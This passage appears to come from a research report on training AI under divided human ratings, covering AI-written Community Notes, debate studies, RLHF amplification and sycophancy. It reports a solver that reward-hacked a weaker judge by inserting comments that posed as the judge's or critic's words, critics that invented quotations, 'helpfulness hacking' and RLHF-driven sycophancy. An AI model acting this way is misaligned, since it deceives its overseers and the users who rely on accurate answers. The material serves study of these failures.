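The third comparison is unfair to the AI notes, though, because where a post had both kinds of note, people had usually written theirs first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human ones. Li and Bakker therefore analysed 108,169 individual ratings of 1,614 AI notes and 1,332 human notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, and left-leaning raters scored them higher by a similar amount. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The AI notes therefore did better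 with the centre and the left and about as well with the right, which is a weaker result than doing better with both sides.

Li and Bakker also recalculated the note terms using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The AI notes also met the threshold slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

In February 2026, X began to let people and the AI model Grok work on the same note. Grok drafts a note on a post that an experienced contributor has flagged. Raters score the draft and suggest changes, and Grok selects which to adopt. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May 5, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source and only 1% of those that expressed a value judgement. Almost half of all suggestions contained nothing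 verifiable.

Final versions had higher note terms than first drafts, and some of the biggest gains came with suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim. Some of that improvement may be luck, because X replaces badly rated versions more readily, and a version that scored low by chance tends to be followed by one that scores higher. X showed 1.8% of collaborative notes. The notes had a median of five raters, too few to qualify for display, and most people who rated a first version did not rate the second. But 76% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other note.

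The biggest AI writer is X's own. Miller and colleagues describe how this Community Writer works:

1. *Choose a post.* A model predicts which posts will end up with a note that X shows, and the system works on those first.
2. *Draft.* Two versions of Grok research the post and write up to three notes each. One is a general model. The other, CN Grok, had extra training on what people had previously found helpful.
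3. *Filter.* Further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. One of them compares screenshots of the post and the cited sources, and rejects a claim about a reused photo unless the source contains the same photo.
4. *Watch the votes.* Once three ratings are in, a model checks every minute whether the note is likely to fail, and deletes it if so.

From June 2 to June 29, 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed. It used 22% of all ratings, partly because of early deletion. Over the year to September 2026, the number of notes shown per day rose by 86%, which Miller and colleagues attribute largely to AI writers.

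These results are impressive, given that the system has to persuade volunteers who know an AI wrote the note. But the results all measure approval. None of the four evaluations reports how often an independent fact-checker found the AI notes accurate.

### When approval from both camps is evidence of accuracy

Whether agreement between camps is good evidence depends on how their mistakes are related. In the last section's figures, the larger camp was right on 55 of 100 anchor questions and the smaller camp on 80, and their errors were unrelated. Two other patterns fit the same scores:

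| How the camps' errors relate | Questions on which they agree | Share of those they get right |
|---|---|---|
| They are never wrong on the same question | 35 | 100% |
| Their errors are unrelated | 53 | 83% |
| Whenever the smaller camp is wrong, so is the larger | 75 | 73% |

Bridging works best in the first pattern, where each camp believes only the falsehoods that favor its own side, so no falsehood wins approval from both. In the last row, agreement is less reliable than the smaller camp alone, which is right 80% of the time. The belief about sugar doesn't follow party lines, so a note repeating it could win approval from both left and right. Adding viewpoints to the formula would not catch this error, because the formula can only discount errors that raters disagree about.

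In the best-known independent check, a team at the University of California San Diego randomly sampled 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. Reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97% of the notes accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. About half the notes cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% cited poor ones, such as blogs.

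With a sample of that size, the true share of accurate notes is probably between 94% and 99%. How much bridging contributed to that accuracy is less clear, because most people who write a sourced note on vaccines may get the facts right anyway. Reviewers would have to compare notes that won agreement with notes that didn't. Writers on vaccine safety can also cite large trials and official records, while someone writing about an hour-old video has much less evidence to cite.

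Newer evidence on accuracy is more limited and consists mainly of individual cases. Columbia Journalism Review reports on a draft note that wrongly accused the broadcaster MSNBC of misusing protest footage. X never approved the note, so the bridging rule worked as intended, but contributors could see the draft and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that was later deleted. An editor at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, said that other notes had been wrong too.

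### True notes that one camp rejects

Suppose the 100 raters in the running example see one note defending A, the false answer, and another defending B, the true one. The 60 who prefer A rate the first note 1 and the second 0, and the 40 who prefer B do the opposite. With a general level of 0.20, both note terms are 0.30, and X shows neither note. As training rewards, these equal terms are better than the Bradley–Terry lead of 0.41 for the false answer, but they give the model no reason to prefer the true one. X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot can't so easily avoid answering a question. If it declines whenever the camps disagree, a camp can block an answer by refusing to agree.

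Real cases of this kind are common. Fortune (2024) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about US elections. For 209 of them (74%), contributors had written accurate notes that X didn't display. In 2026, a rumour spread that an update to the Los Angeles mayoral count had included no votes for the candidate Spencer Pratt. DiResta points out in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that public records refuted the rumour, as did a federal prosecutor aligned with the people most likely to believe it. Community Notes still had trouble correcting it.

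A note can also lose approval later, because X keeps recalculating its score. Chuai and colleagues followed 437,396 notes up to July 2024. X showed 10% of them, and 30% of those later lost approval and disappeared. After a note went public, people with views like the writer's voted it up and people with opposed views voted it down. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear, although people may need corrections most on those subjects.

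Defenders of the system reasonably answer that showing a note too rarely is a different failure from showing a false one, and that caution may be why people on both sides trust the notes they see. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, calls this a paradox of consensus, because confidence in the whole programme could fall if X put notes on more controversial posts. A correction may also achieve little if half of its readers dismiss it, and Li and colleagues say that professional fact-checking is slow, limited in scale and distrusted by large parts of the public.

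That reply is stronger when notes are an optional label than when they are a platform's main defence against falsehoods. ISD sampled popular false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 and found that only 10% had received a visible note, which took an average of 46 hours to appear. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, seriously doubts that such notes can deal with harmful misinformation. The board cited delays, the small number of notes and their dependence on reliable information from elsewhere. The 29 professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* thought community notes and AI writers could usefully add to their work but not replace it.

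### Coordinated votes

Bridging makes it hard for a single camp to get a note published, because the formula attributes that camp's high ratings to its viewpoint. It protects much less against a camp that wants to block a note, because publication requires support from both sides and either side can withhold it.

Columbia Journalism Review documented an attempt to vote down a note that corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note became visible after about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked the more than 160,000 followers of its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its visible status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused this. Reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and one other.

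People can get around the formula with new accounts. The algorithm gives a rater with little history a viewpoint near zero, which makes the product of viewpoints near zero too. It then attributes almost all of that person's rating to the note term, as it would for a neutral rater. A media-literacy expert told DW's *Fact check* that troll farms had noticed this and were using new accounts to get notes published.

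Community Notes is fragile even when raters don't coordinate. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed 184 million ratings and found that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of them. The most active raters were also more polarised than the rest. Rerunning X's algorithm without small groups of these raters noticeably changed which notes appeared. In many cases, a few dozen raters could decide whether the public saw a note.

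Goyal and colleagues propose weighting each rater by how closely their ratings follow note quality after the effect of viewpoint is removed. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy, and simulated attacks changed its scores much less. They measured accuracy as closeness to the score a note gets once all the ratings are in, because there is no agreed measure of a note's true quality. Like Dawid–Skene estimates, the weights can therefore penalize raters who are right when most people in both camps are wrong.

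### Notes written to please

Li and colleagues warn that if helpfulness ratings don't track accuracy perfectly, a model trained on them, as they propose, may learn to write notes that sound neutral and look well sourced but are wrong. They call this "helpfulness hacking" and expect it to get worse as models become better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. They also worry that models will settle on a bland, inoffensive style, and suggest rewarding some variety as well as predicted approval.

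A writer can also please raters by choosing easy subjects. X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit according to its success rate, which is the share of its notes that X shows minus the share that raters reject. A writer with a rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. This limits how many bad drafts volunteers have to rate, but it also discourages true notes that divide raters, since they can lower the writer's success rate. In the Community Writer, the model that picks posts favours ones likely to end in agreement. The model that deletes notes uses votes grouped by viewpoint, so it could delete a true note after the first few objections from one camp.

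The main defence is that people still have the final say. Li and colleagues argue that trust in a note comes from the people who evaluate it, whoever wrote it, and Miller and colleagues point out that AI notes go through the same scoring as human ones. Human rating protects the system's legitimacy and will stop errors that raters can see, but it can't stop the ones they miss, because training on their approval selects for those. The screenshot filter is a better safeguard because it tests part of a note against its source, without relying on anyone's approval. X could go further by having outside experts check a random sample of displayed AI notes every month and feeding the results back into training.

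Li and colleagues also suggest helping raters directly, for instance by having one AI system criticize a note's sources and reasoning while another defends them. Raters would then see objections that are missing from a polished note, but they would still have to judge arguments about claims they may feel strongly about.

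## Helping raters judge claims they hold strong views on

Having one AI system criticise a note while another defends it is a small version of debate, an older proposal for helping people judge answers they can't check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, here a rater, picks the winner. A developer could then train on the rater's verdict instead of their first impression. For the 100 raters who split 60–40 in favour of the false answer, the result depends on how many on each side would change their minds.

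### Debate and consultancy, turn by turn

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to train models:

1. *Answer.* Two AI systems see a question and each state an answer.
2. *Argue.* They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. *Judge.* A person reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
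4. *Reward.* One system's gain is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

Once training is over, the model can answer questions without a debate.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system trained to win should learn to tell the truth, because its opponent could easily refute a false statement. Suppose one system tells the judge that sugar makes children hyperactive, and cites what parents see at parties. The other replies that parents who know what a child has eaten may see what they expect, and that blinded trials found no effect. The first objects that the trials were too small. The second points to a review that pooled 23 of them. The dispute has narrowed from how sugar affects behaviour to what one review found, which the judge could look up.

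Irving and colleagues add the condition that debaters must not be able to fake the evidence they reveal. Two systems can't usefully debate the result of a coin flip if nobody shows the coin. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also questions whether lying is still harder when statements are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are much better at persuasion than they are.

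Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for a single assigned answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later studies. Its judges answered questions about short stories they had not read. In a debate, the judge first gave a probability for each of two answers. Both debaters then wrote opening statements at the same time, and the judge and debaters took turns until the judge chose to stop. Debaters could quote the story, and the software marked genuine quotations. In consultancy, the judge questioned one adviser, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer.

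Consultancy resembles ordinary feedback on one answer. The rater hears from a single source, which may have more information than the rater and which training rewards for winning the rater's approval. Nobody points out what the source leaves out. Michael and colleagues call consultancy a "worst-case variant" of RLHF because half of the consultants set out to mislead, whereas an ordinary model may give correct answers much more than half the time.

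When people did the arguing, many of them from a university debating team, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In debates, 46% of the judges' errors came from honest debaters missing an argument or piece of evidence, while in consultancies, 52% came from consultants obscuring the evidence. As the people arguing become more skilled, errors from missed arguments or evidence should become rarer in debates, and errors from obscured evidence should become more common in consultancies. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were equally accurate with both methods.

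### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 Americans to judge claims about COVID-19. This is a harder test than asking about the plot of an old science fiction story, which few people have strong views on. Half the participants held mainstream views on COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The researchers drew on 121 claims whose answers came from scientific papers, such as a claim that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones.

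Each judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence level. The judge then read arguments from GPT-4o over three rounds, replying with questions or comments, and gave a final verdict. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, each lasting about 11 minutes.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead at the end |
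|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The 15.2 points for mainstream judges are the difference between their final accuracy under debate and under consultancy, not the improvement from debate. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, almost the same as for sceptics. About half of the 15.2-point difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. Among sceptics, debate's 4.7-point lead over consultancy was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

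A lone adviser gives a weak training signal. In the consultancy sessions, judges accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was true and 63% of the time when it was false, so a model rewarded for approval would have only a modest incentive to be truthful. The incentive would be stronger in debate, where the true side won 70% of the time and the false side 30%.

Debate's advantage in these figures depends heavily on assigning half of the consultants to the wrong answer. If consultants had argued for the truth about 70% of the time, judges would have been right as often as they were after debates. A developer whose model is already right more often than that might gain little accuracy from adding an opponent, at least until training teaches the model to persuade.

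Debate also improved the judges' calibration. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy, in which they talked to only one adviser, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25.

The debates came after the consultancy sessions, and Rahman and colleagues invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, chosen for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. Practice and selection could therefore explain part of debate's lead over consultancy. These effects matter less for the rise from 63.2% to 70.1%, which was measured in the same people before and after, though less careful judges might have gained less.

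### Unfamiliar science, one debate per person

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided that flaw in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by giving each judge only one session. They analysed results from 507 judges, in five separate groups, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. For each subject, about half of the judges started with a false general belief, for instance that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers then asked a narrower question whose answer the general belief would influence, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

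In the main debate group of 92 judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen judges moved from the false answer to the true one, and four moved the other way. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among judges who held the false general belief, and from 62% to 70% among those who held the true one. In the consultancy group of 80, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

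The 16-point rise probably overstates how much debate helps. This group happened to start well below 50%, and its final accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is not clearly better than guessing. Two other groups also read debates before a discussion, and they improved by 11 and 4 points. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is a smaller gain, but the final figure is clearly better than chance.

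Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carried over to related claims. After reading about the 1970s ban, for instance, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. On these new questions, 58.4% of 89 people were right, compared with 50.6% on the questions they had answered before the debate. The 58.4% was not significantly different from chance. Carro and colleagues take it as a sign that the benefit transfers, because it is close to the main group's 57.6%. But the plausible range is 49% to 67%, so the benefit could equally well be zero. Transfer matters for training because a developer can stage debates on only a tiny fraction of the claims that users will ask about.

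### Voting and discussion after a debate

Combining several judges' verdicts helped more than letting the judges talk. After 216 people had read debates and answered individually, Carro and colleagues sorted them into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had seen the same debate. The members of each group never met. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

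That is about what the jury theorem predicts. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time should produce a correct majority about 63% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence made only two more of the 72 groups correct, so the case for it is weak so far, though confidence did carry some information after a debate. Of the judges who were at least 75% confident, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all judges in the same sample.

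Discussion made people more confident without making them more accurate. In one condition, small groups read a debate, then discussed it online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator present. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person discussed the claim with two AI models that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. A developer who wants several opinions on a debate should therefore collect them separately.

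The study's evidence on when correct minorities abandon their view comes from panels of AI judges, not from people. Carro and colleagues wrote a true general belief into some judges' instructions and a false one into others', then had the judges read a debate and discuss it. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed models from several companies, with different personas.

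| Panel | Judges with the true belief who gave way when outvoted | Judges with the false belief who gave way when outvoted |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Judges with the true belief gave way more often than the other judges in panels of identical models, but less often in mixed panels. This difference is statistically clear only for panels of seven, where discussion also raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. Because the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

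Requiring a consensus was worse than voting or open discussion. In panels of three identical judges, it lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Most of the drop came from panels in which two of the three judges held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Some of these panels must have abandoned a correct majority view or failed to agree, which counted as an error.

### Why debate helps some judges and not others

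The human studies agree closely on how much better debate does than consultancy, but they differ widely on how accurate judges end up:

| | Michael and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Short stories | COVID-19 | Unfamiliar science and technology |
| Debaters | People | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| What the judge could rely on | Verified quotations | Citations the judge couldn't open | The debaters' arguments |
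| Right after debate | 84% | 70% | 58% |
| Right after consultancy | 74% | 60% | 49% |

Debate leads by nine or ten points each time, though the lead in the last column could be chance. Final accuracy is highest where judges had evidence that the debaters could not fake. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this evidence was the cause, but the pattern fits the condition about the coin. Verified quotations will also be harder to provide for disputed facts. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters both reliable web pages and pages containing misinformation, as a real search would. A program can confirm that a quotation appears on a page, but the judge still has to decide whether to believe the page.

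Prior beliefs matter in both recent studies, but neither tests claims that a whole camp confidently rejects. The COVID-19 sceptics held strong general views, yet they started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges (62% against 64%), so most of the specific claims can't have divided the two camps sharply. Beliefs about science and technology had a much larger effect on the narrower claims, but people held those beliefs loosely, and the subjects were chosen for being unfamiliar. A claim rejected that firmly by a whole camp would probably be harder to correct. Among COVID-19 judges who were wrong at first, debate changed the minds of 62% of those with low confidence, but only 33% of those who were at least 70% confident.

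The gap in knowledge between debater and judge helps explain the mixed results for AI judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, most of the commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested were already right at least 85% of the time, which left little room for debate to help. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Small models could have gained more but judged arguments poorly. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, largely because it favoured whichever side it read first. It was right 68% of the time when the true argument came first and 27% when it came second.

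Instructing AI judges to hold a false belief made some of them harder to correct. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. Rahman and colleagues had earlier found more promising results with GPT-4o judges. Given the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs, these judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the people. But instructing a model to hold a belief is a poor substitute for real conviction, and the model may have already learned the answer from its training text.

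Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, propose a more exact rule for when debate helps, based on coding and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the objections without checking them. In a later article, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps only when the judge has a certain minimum ability.

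Their rule is based on only five pairings and on AI judges, but a developer could test it on people with anchor questions. The developer would check that the critic gets more of these questions right than the raters do, and that raters look up the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals. If that holds for people, showing raters an answer with one independent critique would be much cheaper than running a debate.

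### What a debate could do to the 60–40 split

The two recent human studies suggest roughly how the 100 raters would respond to a debate between A, the false answer, and B, the true one. In the main group of 92 people, 35% of those who began with the false answer switched to the true one, and 11% of those who began with the true answer switched away. At those rates, 21 of the 60 would move to B and four of the 40 would move to A, giving B a majority of 57 to 43. In the COVID-19 debates the rates were about 45% and 15%, which would give B a majority of 61 to 39.

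With 57 of the 100 raters choosing B, the Bradley–Terry lead changes from 0.41 for the false answer to ln(57/43), or 0.28, for the true one. The majority label also changes to the true answer, which matters more to a developer who keeps only that label.

Confident raters would be harder to persuade. Among COVID-19 judges who began at least 70% confident, 33% of those who were wrong switched to the true answer and 13% of those who were right switched away from it. At those rates, B would still lead 55 to 45. If 13% of the 40 raters who started out right switched away, B would win as long as more than a quarter of the 60 who started out wrong switched to it. On a question tied to party loyalty, that many may not switch.

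Debates also take time. At 11 minutes per session, 100 raters would spend about 18 hours on this one question. Irving and colleagues suggest having a reward model judge most of the debates, which would save money but carry over the human judges' remaining errors.

### From better verdicts to a more accurate model

None of the studies with human judges trained a model on the judges' verdicts. The evidence on training comes mainly from AI judges and from questions with known answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave early evidence that a judge becomes more accurate when the debating models are trained to win, after an earlier attempt found no significant gain.

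*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, provides the strongest evidence so far that debate can improve the model itself. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct without seeing an answer key. In ordinary training, the judge saw only the solution. In debate training, a second copy of the stronger model criticised the solution before the judge decided, and received whatever share of the reward the solver lost.

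Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that posed as the judge's or the critic's words. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held steady after peaking at 74.7%, slightly above the 72.6% peak without a critic. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

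The steadiness is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The critics did not become honest, though. When Kenton and colleagues let critics write at any length, the critics won almost every time by swaying the judge with long objections, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer. Even then, critics learned to quibble over a problem's wording, and telling them to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because they were rewarded for attacking solutions. With an even weaker judge, they invented quotations from the solution. The solver still improved, perhaps because a correct solution remained its best defence.

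This is less reassuring for disputed facts than for mathematics. Someone judging a mathematical argument can catch an invented quotation by rereading the solution, and can sometimes work out the answer independently. A rater who can't open the sources can't check a claim about vaccine trials in either way. If most raters trust an unreliable source, a model trained to win their verdicts could learn to cite it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that plausible but unsound arguments may be much harder to detect where no objective answer is available, and leave such questions for future work.

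The debaters in the COVID-19 and science studies had instructions to be persuasive but had not been trained to persuade those judges. The judges' accuracy after debates, 70% or 59%, may therefore change if debaters are trained for thousands of rounds to persuade them. It could rise if honest debaters get better at exposing errors, or fall if dishonest ones get better at exploiting what a group of judges already believes.

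In a direct test, the developer would train one copy of a model on raters' unaided choices about disputed claims and another copy on choices made after debates, then compare the two models' answers about new claims without debates. The new claims should include some that contradict each camp's beliefs, because a model could otherwise improve on average while still repeating the larger camp's mistakes.

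## What reward training does to a split verdict and to users' mistaken beliefs

Without a debate, the 100 raters still split 60–40 in favour of A, the false answer, and the reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. Training the language model to earn more reward can make it answer A almost every time, even with a lead this small. A user who asks once would then see no sign that 40 raters had disagreed.

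### From 60–40 to near certainty

If training finds the best trade-off between reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is weaker when β is larger, each answer's new probability is proportional to

starting probability × exp(β × reward)

Dividing A's value by B's gives the odds between them:

odds of A to B = starting odds × exp(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

Since the lead here is ln(60/40), the last factor is 1.5 to the power β.

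| β | A, if the model starts at 50% A | A, if the model starts at 10% A | B, if a debate first moves the raters to 57–43 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 57% |
| 5 | 88% | 46% | 80% |
| 10 | 98% | 86% | 94% |

At β = 1, a model that began evenly divided reproduces the raters' split. At β = 10, it gives A 98% of the time, although the raters are no surer and there is no new evidence. If A is wrong and the model learned the right answer in pretraining, it still comes to favor A, but only at a larger β.

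The arithmetic is the same when the majority favours a true answer. If raters favour B by 57 to 43 after a debate, the model gives B 94% of the time at β = 10. Which answer leads therefore matters more than the size of the lead, so a modest improvement in raters' judgement can change nearly every answer the model gives.

Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large at this stage. Real training only approximates the formula, partly because it adjusts the same parameters for every question. No value of β is high in itself, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β.

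Some developers skip this training and use best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the answers differ only in their factual claim, the reward model picks A unless all N say B, however small A's lead is. With N = 4, a model that says A 50% of the time before selection gives A 94% of the time after it.

A developer could lower β, but the same setting usually applies to everything else the model learns from raters, such as following instructions. Giving raters a third answer that reports the dispute seems more promising.

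### How a third answer can change the winner

Suppose answer H explains that people disagree and why. The 60 raters rank A first, the 40 rank B first, and both groups rank H second. Nobody ranks H last, but the reward model ranks A highest.

The reason is that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count, as *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers. A beats both H and B with 60%, so its average is 60%. H gets 40% against A and 60% against B, an average of 50%, and B averages 40%.

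Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that ranking answers by reward produces the same order as ranking them by their actual average share. When the model's fit can't improve, the average share it predicts for each answer equals the actual one. The predicted share rises with the answer's reward, so the two orders must match. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for every answer, which real reward models don't have.

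A different third answer can reverse the verdict. Suppose the question is how much a policing scheme reduced burglary. Answer A is "a lot", B is "a little" and C is "not at all", and B is true. The 60 rank the answers A, B, C. The 40 rank them B, C, A, because A is furthest from what they believe. B now wins an average of 70% across its two comparisons, since 40% prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices scores B about 0.31 higher than A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

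*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same pattern, with five people choosing a favourite colour. Three of them put blue first, but red wins the count with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. Blue would have won if green had not been an option.

In the policing example, B won because it was the compromise, and a compromise need not be true. The result is also fragile:

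| What the developer collects | A's average | B's average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's honest choices | 60% | 70% | B |
| Only the majority's choice on each pair | 100% | 50% | A |
| Honest choices, with four near-copies of B | 60% | 58% | A |
| Choices in which the 60 pretend to prefer C to B | 60% | 40% | A |

Near-copies matter in practice because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are close to others, but the developer has to decide what counts as close. The last row shows that raters can manipulate a Borda count too, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out.

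Maura-Rivero and colleagues would replace the Borda count with a maximal lottery, a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a majority vote. If one answer beats each of the others, it gets all the probability. That is a sensible way to respect a majority's taste in colours, but in the policing example it would always give A, the false answer.

### Learning a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues trace these problems to hidden context, which is anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. On a disputed fact, it could include whether a rater has read the trials. They prove that when there is hidden context, a developer can't always recover an answer's average value to people from comparisons, however many it collects.

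Their remedy is to have the reward model output a distribution of possible rewards for each answer. In one version, it gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60–40 split requires the fraction to be about 0.25. A small lead with little spread fits this as well as a large lead with a wide spread, so the model has to learn the spread from comparisons with other answers.

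The researchers tested this on a mixture of judgements from raters told to choose the more helpful answer and raters told to choose the more harmless one. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction a rater had followed. The text alone explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the mixture, so the method detected that information was missing.

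They then scored each answer by the low end of its distribution, which penalises answers that some raters might strongly dislike. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Low-end scoring with another version of the method cut this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

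With the 100 raters, a low-end score could favour H, the answer that reports the dispute, because both camps find it tolerable. That would be better than giving A 98% of the time. But the spread doesn't show which camp is right, so the same score would also favour a hedge wherever a large camp rejects a settled fact, which could create false balance.

### When agreeing with the user earns more reward

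The discussion so far has assumed that every user gets the same answer. But people often reveal their beliefs when they ask a question, and reward training can encourage sycophancy, where the model endorses a user's false beliefs.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. They consider questions in which the user has signalled a false belief, and sort the model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that don't. Assuming that training finds the best trade-off, they prove that

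change in the rate of agreement = Cov(agreement, exp(β × reward)) / average of exp(β × reward)

Here Cov is the covariance, calculated over the starting model's answers. It is positive if agreement tends to go with higher values of exp(β × reward). For small β, the change is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for not agreeing)

where p is the starting model's rate of agreement. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing answers all score 0.5 higher than the others. Training raises the rate to 41% at β = 1 and 84% at β = 5. If the model had started at 1%, it would reach only 11% at β = 5, so firm knowledge from pretraining gives some protection.

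When β is large, training can favor a type of answer that scores lower on average if a few answers of that type score very high. Suppose all correcting answers score 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 2. Agreeing answers score lower on average. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, training lowers that share to 49% at β = 1 but raises it to 95% at β = 3.

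The extra reward for agreement has to come from raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues trace it to mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. They average the log odds that a rater chooses agreement across these pairs. They prove that, when the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, agreement has the higher mean reward if and only if this average is above zero.

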